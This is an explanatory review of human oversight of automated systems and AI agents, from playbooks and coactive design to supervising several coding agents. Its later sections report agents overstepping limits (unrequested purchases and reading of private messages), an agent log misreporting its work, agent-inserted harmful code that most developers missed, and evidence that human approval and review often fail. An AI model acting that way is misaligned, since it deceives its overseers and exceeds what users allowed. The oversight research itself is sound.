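Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman (2007) described sharing control as a three-way trade-off among performance, workload and predictability. For a given level of performance, an operator who manages the details herself has more work, while one who leaves them to the machine is less able to predict what it will do. Better design can ease the trade-off, but it probably can't provide both low workload and complete predictability in a complicated task.

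To ease it, they propose a "playbook", named after a sports team's set of rehearsed plans. A captain can call a play in a word or two because every player already knows its parts. In the same way, an operator and a machine can share a set of plans, each broken down into smaller tasks. The operator names a plan and adds as much or as little detail as she wants, and the machine fills in the rest within those limits.

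A programmer could use a play called "update library" with a software agent. By default, the agent would copy the program, install the new version, run the tests and report the results. On a busy day she might give only the name of the library. Before an important release, she might also forbid changes to certain files and ask to approve each step. In both cases she knows roughly what the agent will do, which she would not if she had just told it to "sort out the old libraries".

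Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues (2005) tested this kind of delegation in a game in which people directed a team of robots. Participants generally did better when they could both call plays and direct robots by hand than when the experimenters restricted how they could give instructions. But a game has only a few useful plays, and designers must find them in advance. Operators still have to work out any other plan by hand, probably when they have the least time.

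Adaptable control is the better default when the operator has time to decide, because it keeps her informed about who is doing what. When a decision is needed within seconds, the machine may have to act first, as with the speed brakes in Inagaki's example of the Cali crash. Johnson also suggests letting operators configure the triggers themselves. A controller could decide during a quiet hour that the machine should take over routine messages whenever she has more than twelve aircraft. She would get help without asking, but she would need to remember the rule, and a colleague who took over her position would need to know it too.

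## Working as a team by predicting and directing each other

When an air traffic controller hands her routine messages to a machine during a busy hour, she still needs to know what it has sent, and it still needs her corrections when plans change. The Fitts list and other ways of dividing work leave out these needs. Some researchers therefore begin a design by asking how the operator and the machine depend on each other, using human teamwork as their model.

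### From dividing work to managing dependence

Herbert Clark, who studied language, used the term "joint activity" for a sustained series of actions in which what each party does depends on what the other does. Two people carrying a table upstairs divide the job by each taking an end, but they still have to lift together, agree which way to turn and stop if one of them slips. Similarly, a pianist may play the same notes in a solo and a duet, but in the duet she also has to listen and keep time with someone else.

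In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) built a design method around this dependence. They call a dependence hard if the job can't go ahead without it. For example, a robot that can't recognise a hose needs someone to show it where the hose is. A soft dependence only offers a chance to do better, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. They suspect, but have not measured, that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they manage soft dependences.

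Meeting one need often creates another. A guide dog helps a blind person avoid obstacles, but the person then needs a way to control where the dog goes. Similarly, a pilot who gets an autopilot needs a way to keep track of what it is doing.

### What people expect of a team member

In *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) set out four conditions for joint activity among people. Team members agree, usually without saying so, to work together and to warn the others before dropping out. They can predict one another's actions well enough to plan their own. They can direct one another as conditions and priorities change. They also maintain common ground, which is the shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they use to understand one another's messages.

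Common ground takes work even when everyone has the same information. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to make sure.

An autopilot is a poor team member when it hides the effects of icing, much as the autopilot of a Boeing 747 once hid a failing engine. As ice on one wing reduces that wing's lift, the autopilot corrects more and more strongly until it can barely correct any further.

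This silence breaks all four conditions. The autopilot doesn't warn the pilots that it is about to disconnect. The pilots predict that it will keep the aircraft level, because it always has. They could direct it to leave the icy air, but they don't know they need to. They have also lost common ground with the autopilot, because they believe the flight is going smoothly while its data show that it isn't.

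Designers usually respond by adding an alarm with a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues object that such alarms tend to sound too early or too late. If the autopilot can apply at most 10 units of correction, an alarm set at 5 would sound repeatedly in gusty weather as the correction rises and falls. An alarm set at 9 wouldn't sound in the gusts, but if ice adds 1 unit a minute, the pilots would have only a minute before the autopilot reaches its limit. A display of the trend would be more useful. If it showed that the correction had climbed steadily from 2 units to 5 in three minutes, the pilots could tell that they had about five minutes left.

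A machine that keeps adjusting to its operator can be a worse partner because the operator finds it harder to predict. Klein and colleagues suggest using policies, which are limits that people can set and change while the machine is running. If a software agent may not delete files without approval, a programmer can predict that the files will still be there, even if she doesn't know how the agent will solve the problem.

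Klein and colleagues also count keeping the effort of coordination low among a team member's duties. They support their argument with examples, not an experiment. In 2004 they thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into the agreements people make with one another, but they expected that agents might eventually take part as a young child or a novice does.

### Coactive design, step by step

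*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) turned these ideas into two basic requirements for engineers. Users should be able to see what a machine is doing and will do next, and be able to redirect it. Johnson and colleagues use three requirements. Observability means each party can see what matters about the other's state and the task. Predictability means each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to rely on them. Directability means each can influence what the other does. The aim is to provide enough of each for the job, since too much information can also cause trouble.

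Their procedure has five steps:

1. List the subtasks and the knowledge, skills and abilities that each one needs.
2. List the possible arrangements, with a main performer and one or more helpers.
3. Rate the performer on each subtask: can do it, can do it but not reliably, can contribute but needs help, or can't do it. Then rate the helper: could make it more efficient, could make it more reliable, must help, or can't help.
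4. Choose which kinds of help to support, and work out what each party must be able to see, predict and direct.
5. Build the features that meet these needs, and check whether each one has changed any of the other ratings.

*A Behavior Architecture for Fast Humanoid Robot Door Traversals* (Calvert, Penco and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to Nadia, a humanoid robot that opens doors with help from an operator at a screen. The table below covers part of that job, with the robot as the performer. The ratings are inferences from the paper's description of the robot's abilities.

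| Subtask | Robot | Operator | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the handle | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make it more reliable | A view of the door with the detected handle marked, and a way to correct the position |
| Check that the door is closed | Can't do it | Must help | A view of the door, and a way to hold the robot back |
| Grasp the handle | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make it more reliable | A preview of the hand's movement, and a way to change or repeat it |
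| Walk through | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make it more reliable | A preview of the steps, and a way to move them |

The second row is easy to overlook, because the robot has no step called "check that the door is closed". It can't detect the door frame, so it assumes that every door starts closed. The operator needs to know about this assumption, or she may send the robot to a door that is ajar.

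Before the robot makes each movement of the grasp, the operator sees a transparent copy of it make that movement. If the hand is going to miss, she can change its position. She can also run the actions one at a time or let the robot continue by itself. While it moves, a plot turns red if the hand strays too far from its planned path.

Walking through the doorway needs a different kind of help. The robot's shoulders are 85% as wide as the doorway and sway as it walks, so with normal steps it hit the frame and fell. Before the robot walks, the operator can prevent this by placing narrower steps that straddle the threshold.

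Nadia gets through a door in 20 to 30 seconds, many times faster than the laboratory's earlier robots. Calvert and colleagues credit the interface along with faster hardware, better perception and overlapping movements, so the result doesn't show how much the design method contributed. The doors were also laboratory models without the top of the frame.

### A contest between design approaches

Johnson and colleagues had earlier used coactive design in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Twenty-six teams controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. Because of the delay, an operator could do little to help the robot balance, so Johnson's team put a lot of effort into making it walk reliably. The operator could easily recognise a hose on a table, so the team didn't build software to do that.

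Their attempt to automate picking up the hose shows why the last step of the procedure matters. They recorded a successful series of movements and had the robot replay it. The replay often failed because the robot couldn't check its grasp and the operator had no chance to check it either. They then let the operator play the recording one step at a time, but she had to abandon it if a step failed. In the final version, she could also change, repeat or skip steps.

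In five runs of the hose task, the team used 50 recordings, and half needed some intervention. Eight failed, but the operator recovered each time by retrying or using another approach. The team also kept an older method of control, moving the robot's arm joint by joint. It accounted for only 1% of arm commands, but the team says three of the five runs would have failed without it.

The team came first with 52 points, ahead of 39 for the runner-up. This result is good evidence that a robot with a closely involved operator can do well, even under rules that penalised heavy communication between them. It is weaker evidence for the method, because the teams also differed in programming skill, walking software and practice. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have thought of the same features without the method.

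### Shared knowledge or interaction?

A nurse in a practised surgical team may hand over an instrument before the surgeon asks for it. In 1993 Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse attributed this kind of anticipation to shared mental models. Team members who have similar ideas of the task, the equipment and one another's roles can predict what the others will need, even when they are too busy to talk.

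John Mathieu and colleagues tested the idea in 2000 with 56 pairs of students in a simulated combat aircraft. Each student rated how closely various parts of the work were related, and the researchers compared each pair's ratings. Pairs with more similar ratings worked together better, and better teamwork was associated with better results. But similarity isn't enough by itself. The second officer and the master of the Royal Majesty agreed on the ship's position but were both wrong.

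In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) describe their theory of interactive team cognition, which treats a team's communication and coordination as its thinking. Like Stanton's studies of situation awareness, their studies trace the messages between members instead of comparing what each person knows. They also record when each message is sent, because even the right information is of little use if it arrives too late.

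One recent result fits Cooke's view. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, describe an experiment in which people and a robot did a simulated search and rescue task. Structured exercises improved participants' understanding of the robot but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. This doesn't rule out shared mental models, because participants may have learned things about the robot that the task did not require. The two theories are also compatible in practice, because a person who knows what a colleague needs is more likely to send it in time.

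### A synthetic pilot joins two people

Cooke and colleagues studied three-member teams that photographed targets from a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. The navigator sent the pilot information about the next target. The pilot and photographer then agreed on a height and speed, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good. All three communicated by typed messages during 40-minute missions.

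The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a synthetic pilot for these teams with ACT-R, a computer model of human memory and thinking. The pilot had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. In 120 test runs with simple simulated partners, it scored 889 points, while human pilots in the experiment averaged 767. Cooke and colleagues still expected it to do better alone than as a team member.

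*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared three types of team. The pilot was synthetic in ten teams, a novice in ten, and an experimenter trained to coordinate well in ten. The navigator and photographer were always ordinary participants.

| Measure | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Trained pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | Same as novice teams | Same as synthetic teams | Best |
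| Efficiency at targets | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| Information | More requested than volunteered | More volunteered | More volunteered |
| Pattern of messages | Rigid | Unstable | In between |

To measure efficiency at a target, the researchers gave each team 1,000 points, then subtracted one for every second it spent in range and 200 for a bad or missed photograph. A team that got a good picture after 90 seconds would score 910. The overall score also included factors such as missed targets and time spent with warnings showing, so a team could lose time at targets without doing worse overall.

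Differences in how information moved may explain some of this delay. Researchers call it pushing when a member sends information unasked and pulling when a member has to request it. If the navigator pushes a height limit to the pilot before the aircraft arrives, the pilot doesn't have to ask for it and wait. The whole team's habits changed in synthetic teams, even though only one member was a machine. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of the field, treats the lack of pushing as a sign that these teams were worse at anticipating what others needed.

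People's beliefs about the pilot also mattered. In an earlier experiment, the navigator and photographer thought the pilot was synthetic, but it was another participant. Cooke and Myers (2013), in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, reported at an early stage that people ignored this pilot and sent it terse messages. But the later analysis showed that people who thought the pilot was synthetic liked it more, found the work easier and gave it more suggestions. Their teams also planned less and were less efficient at targets than teams that knew the pilot was human.

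Unexpected events are a harder test of a team. In the comparison of the three types, synthetic and novice teams handled them about equally well, and teams with a trained pilot did better. However, *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that draws on other fields, reports that teams with a machine member have lower shared awareness of such events and struggle to reorganise. In a third experiment, where a person played the synthetic pilot, teams got better over ten missions at handling equipment failures but worse at handling failures of the pilot. They handled simulated cyber-attacks poorly throughout.

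Cooke can point out that the synthetic pilot had excellent test scores but its team was not excellent. A supporter of shared mental models could answer that the pilot didn't send its partners information because it had a poor model of what they needed. The experiments don't separate the two explanations. They also used only one kind of task, and the pilot had limited language skills, so a newer machine might volunteer information much more readily.

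### Can a machine be a teammate?

Researchers who call machines teammates usually use the word in a limited sense. In a 2022 review of experiments on human–autonomy teams, Thomas O'Neill and colleagues counted a machine as a teammate only if it had some independence and a role of its own that others depended on. A US National Academies report from the same year also used the team as its model, but with people in charge and without assuming that the machine was their equal.

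Tsamados and colleagues think this model suits systems based on foundation models better than supervision does. A fixed division of tasks can't cover every situation such a system might work in, so the operator and the system need to be able to rearrange the work as they go. In their view, control comes from people and machines together rather than from human supervision alone.

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass objected in 2007 that robots lack a sense of self and humanlike mental models. They expected people to find such robots untrustworthy and reject them as teammates. Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate" because a computer can't take responsibility for its actions, and he would prefer that designers make powerful tools that people clearly control. An operator who hears "teammate" may also expect the machine to understand her aims and warn her when something is wrong, as a human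 colleague would.

This objection applies to how people think about the machine more than to how designers should build it. A tool is also better if it shows when it is near its limits. Blind people can work closely with a guide dog without holding it responsible for the route, so the benefits of coordination don't depend on treating the other party as human.

An experiment could separate the effect of calling a machine a teammate from the effect of designing it to act like one. Everyone would do the same job, but researchers would describe the machine to half of them as a teammate and to the other half as a tool. Within each half, some people would get a machine that volunteers information and signals its limits, and others would get one that does neither. The researchers would record how much useful information people sent to the machine, how many of its unannounced failures they caught,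 and whom they held responsible for mistakes.

If people who heard the machine called a "teammate" shared more information and got better results without missing more failures, the word would be useful. If they waited for warnings that never came, Shneiderman's worry would be justified. If the design made a difference but the word did not, the argument about the word would matter little to operators. The experiment with the falsely labelled pilot suggests that words can matter, but it compared "synthetic" with "human" and did not test "teammate".

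Experiments with language models have mostly measured the quality of the work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble who developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People who worked alone with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it. The AI therefore replaced some of what a colleague contributes, but people used it by typing requests, as they would with a tool.

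Harang Ju and Sinan Aral came closer to studying a team in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025). More than 2,000 people made advertisements in a shared workspace with either another person or an AI agent that could also edit the work. People with an AI partner produced more advertisements each and wrote better text, while human pairs made better images. When the researchers published the advertisements, those from human-AI pairs and human pairs performed about equally well. Because a person can inspect an advertisement before it appears, neither study tests what happens when a partner in a fast-moving task reaches its limits and gives no sign of it.

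## Supervising several machines or software agents at once

If a machine can work acceptably for several minutes without help, its operator can look after another one in the meantime. Researchers studying ground robots used this to make a simple estimate of how many machines one person can supervise, and others later applied it to drones. The estimate also helps in thinking about programmers who run several software agents at once, although it fits their work less well.

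### The fan-out estimate

Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working acceptably again. Fan-out is the largest number of machines that one person can supervise:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for 6 minutes before it needs a new instruction, and the operator takes 2 minutes to work one out and send it. She can supervise an estimated 6/2 + 1 = 4 drones, because while one flies by itself, she has time to spend 2 minutes on each of the other three.

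This is a best case because it requires the drones to need help one at a time and the operator to notice each need immediately. The formula also assumes identical machines doing independent work. If a flood closed a main road, for example, several driverless cars under one remote supervisor might need help at the same moment.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a machine spends waiting for the operator:

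fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits 1 minute, the estimate falls to 6/(2 + 1) + 1 = 3. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs attention.

A drone waiting for attention doesn't take up the operator's time the way interaction does. With a 1-minute wait, each drone needs 2 minutes of her attention in every 9, so she could still supervise four. But each drone would perform badly for part of its flight. Cummings and Mitchell therefore let waiting time lower the number of drones they calculate she can supervise, and they present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction.

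### Four drones and one operator

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting in a simulation of drones attacking air defences. Twelve people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervised four drones. Each person used one of four scheduling aids, with three people per aid. The simplest aid was a table of times, and the most automated one armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Everyone did one quieter and one busier half-hour session.

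Needs that the operator had not noticed accounted for 63% of waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Including waiting time cut the estimated fan-out for the busier session by between 36% and 67%, depending on the aid. The cut was 36% even with the aid that activated automatically.

One of the aids, which highlighted upcoming busy periods in the schedule and recommended ways to avoid them, made matters worse. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected drones that needed immediate help, and long queues formed.

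Only three people used each aid, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The experiment shows where the delays came from, but because everyone supervised four drones throughout, it doesn't test whether people start to fail at the number of drones the formula gives.

### Too busy or too idle

Utilisation is the share of time an operator is busy with a task. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when utilisation was above 70%.

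The basic fan-out estimate does not account for this limit. Each drone in the example needs the operator's attention for 2 minutes of every 8, so four of them keep her busy 100% of the time. At 70% busy, she could manage 2.8 drones, which in practice means two.

Giving the operator only one drone would leave her idle three-quarters of the time, and the vigilance experiments showed that bored operators also miss things. In the simulation, unnoticed needs caused most of the waiting even in the quieter session. But they caused a larger share of it in the busier session, so the results give more reason to worry about overload than idleness.

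### Running several coding agents

Some programmers now supervise several coding agents at once, much as drone operators supervise several drones. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers in their own research organisation who regularly did this. Eight of them usually ran three agents. The developers typically started another agent because they were waiting for the first to finish. One who ran five or six said he was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine", which suggests his utilisation was well above 70%.

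Long and colleagues then built a tool that helps developers plan the work, keeps a log for each agent and shows on a dashboard which agents need an answer. Sixteen developers used it for one set of six small programming tasks and worked without it on another, with 20 minutes for each set. With the tool, they ran an average of 3.3 agents at their busiest moment, compared with 2.3 without it, and completed tasks 63% faster. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

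In the model, a dashboard shortens the time an agent waits because its operator has not noticed that it needs attention. This is useful because 11 of the 16 developers had missed changes in an agent's status in their earlier work. But the experiment left out reviewing and merging the code, which may take up much of the interaction time in a real project. The developers might not have managed the extra agent if they had also had to check its code.

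Coding agents are also less independent of one another than the model assumes. Fourteen of the 16 participants had previously seen agents make overlapping or conflicting changes. The same number found switching between agents mentally taxing because they had to remember what each was doing. Cummings and Mitchell counted this reorientation as part of interaction time but could not measure it separately.

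### How experienced users supervise Claude Code

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the largest body of data on how people supervise agents. For this paper, the AI company Anthropic analysed sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

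Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with new users checking each action beforehand and experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. A drone operator makes a similar change when she switches from steering to supervising.

The figures are also consistent with experienced users simply checking less, which is less reassuring. They still let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that they "don't intervene much more often". If an agent takes 12 actions per turn, a user who approves each one has 1,200 chances in 100 turns to stop a mistake before it happens. Four extra interruptions don't make up for losing those chances if she used to consider every request, but she has lost little if she was approving them all without reading.

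The reasons for interrupting don't settle the question. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because users wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more interruptions anyway.

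These data do not show whether users interrupted at the right moments. Researchers would also need to know when the agent had gone wrong and how often users failed to step in when they should have. Anthropic uses its findings to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action. The company may be right, but it sells the product, and its finding that people approve more actions automatically does not show that they supervise well.

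The agent can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. When the agent asks, the user doesn't have to notice that it needs help, but it can't ask about a mistake it hasn't detected.

### Approving actions without reading them

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who receive many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Independent studies suggest that careless approval is common, but they do not suggest that fatigue is the only cause.

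*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of action, such as running risky commands and connecting to outside services. Of the developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. They were most careful with requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, but 21% often approved those without close review.

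Developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote were not much more careful about the agents' actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reviewing the code later can't make up for this, because an agent can read a password file without leaving a trace in the code.

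Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, since heavy users could both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The survey relied on self-reports from volunteers who don't represent all developers, so the comparisons between groups are more useful than the overall percentages.

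*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether a better approval system would help. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

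| Approval system | Average requests | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user decides on every action | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| A model approves some actions and asks about the rest | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The user sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The model asked the user about all seven unrequested actions, so people in the second group saw each of them among fewer harmless requests. This did not make them noticeably more careful. In the third group, people could set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

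Setting rules in advance resembles the playbook, but it saves work only if people commit themselves, and most of these participants postponed the decision.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Yan added people to the rules group late in recruitment, so the comparison was not fully random. Some of the unrequested actions may have been welcome, since most people in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The experiment also covered only 18 actions in a few minutes, so it can't show what happens after months of approving requests.

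Future systems may learn from a user's past approvals. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. A system that made this mistake would treat a user's careless approvals as a permanent rule. Their study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, is based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners.

### Missing mistakes in finished work

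An operator can also leave an agent alone and check the result, but people miss many mistakes that way. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed its tests, and sometimes contained a defect that the tests did not catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects and still felt highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem.

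Deliberate sabotage may be even harder to catch. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect harmful code that an agent had inserted. Even when a warning appeared, 56% accepted the code.

In the first study reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people each supervise a web-browsing agent on three tasks at once. Of the 31 attempts that neither ran out of time nor hit technical problems, the person and agent together got 16 wrong. In one case the agent logged that it had put three items in an online shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two.

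The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. In a test, another 12 people found errors faster with this display, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. The study may have been too small to detect a moderate gain in accuracy.

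The new display can let more mistakes through each hour because the operator checks more answers. Suppose she checks 10 answers an hour and misses two mistakes. If the display lets her check 15 equally well, she will miss three an hour. By the fan-out formula, the display is still an improvement, because faster checking means shorter interaction time.

### When checking takes as long as the work

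A drone that leaves its route shows up on the map, but a coding agent's mistake can look like finished work until a customer finds it weeks later. Although nobody noticed, the agent needed attention all that time, and a manager estimating waiting time from the activity logs would record none. The estimated fan-out would therefore be too high, and the error would be largest for the operators who missed the most mistakes.

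Neglect time is hard to measure for the same reason. Anthropic found that a typical Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand ran for over 45 minutes in early January 2026. These figures measure how long the agent ran before it stopped, which can be longer than it worked acceptably, because an agent can go wrong in the second minute and continue for another forty.

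An agent's ability can also vary between tasks that look alike. Suppose it can work alone for an hour on half its tasks but for only 2 minutes on the rest, and each intervention takes 10 minutes. The average neglect time is 31 minutes, which gives a fan-out of about 4. If the operator can't tell the tasks apart in advance, she has to check every one after 2 minutes to be safe, which reduces her fan-out to 1.2.

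She would do better if her trust differed between the two kinds of task. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the type of development work explained only about 2% of the variation in how much autonomy developers gave their agents, while differences between developers explained 28%. Most of the variation remained unexplained, so individual developers may still distinguish between tasks in ways that the averages hide.

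The most serious limit is the time needed to check the work. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. One minute of an agent's output would therefore take 3.5 to 10 minutes to read. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up.

Suppose a developer needs 60 minutes to make a change herself. An agent makes it in 10 minutes, and she takes 30 minutes to check it. She can finish at most two changes an hour, however many agents she runs, and extra agents only lengthen the queue of unchecked work. If checking takes 60 minutes, she finishes no more than she would by hand.

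An operator who supervises more agents has to check less of what they do. How much the operator can safely skip depends on more than the agents' accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 200 requests a day, that is about 78 reviews instead of 59. The second system may have needed less review because it was better at identifying its own doubtful answers.

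*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that many people who supervise software agents already check selectively because they can't inspect everything as it happens. It makes sense to concentrate checks on actions that would do serious harm or can't be undone. Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the answers were firm limits on the agents, visible actions or reversible changes.
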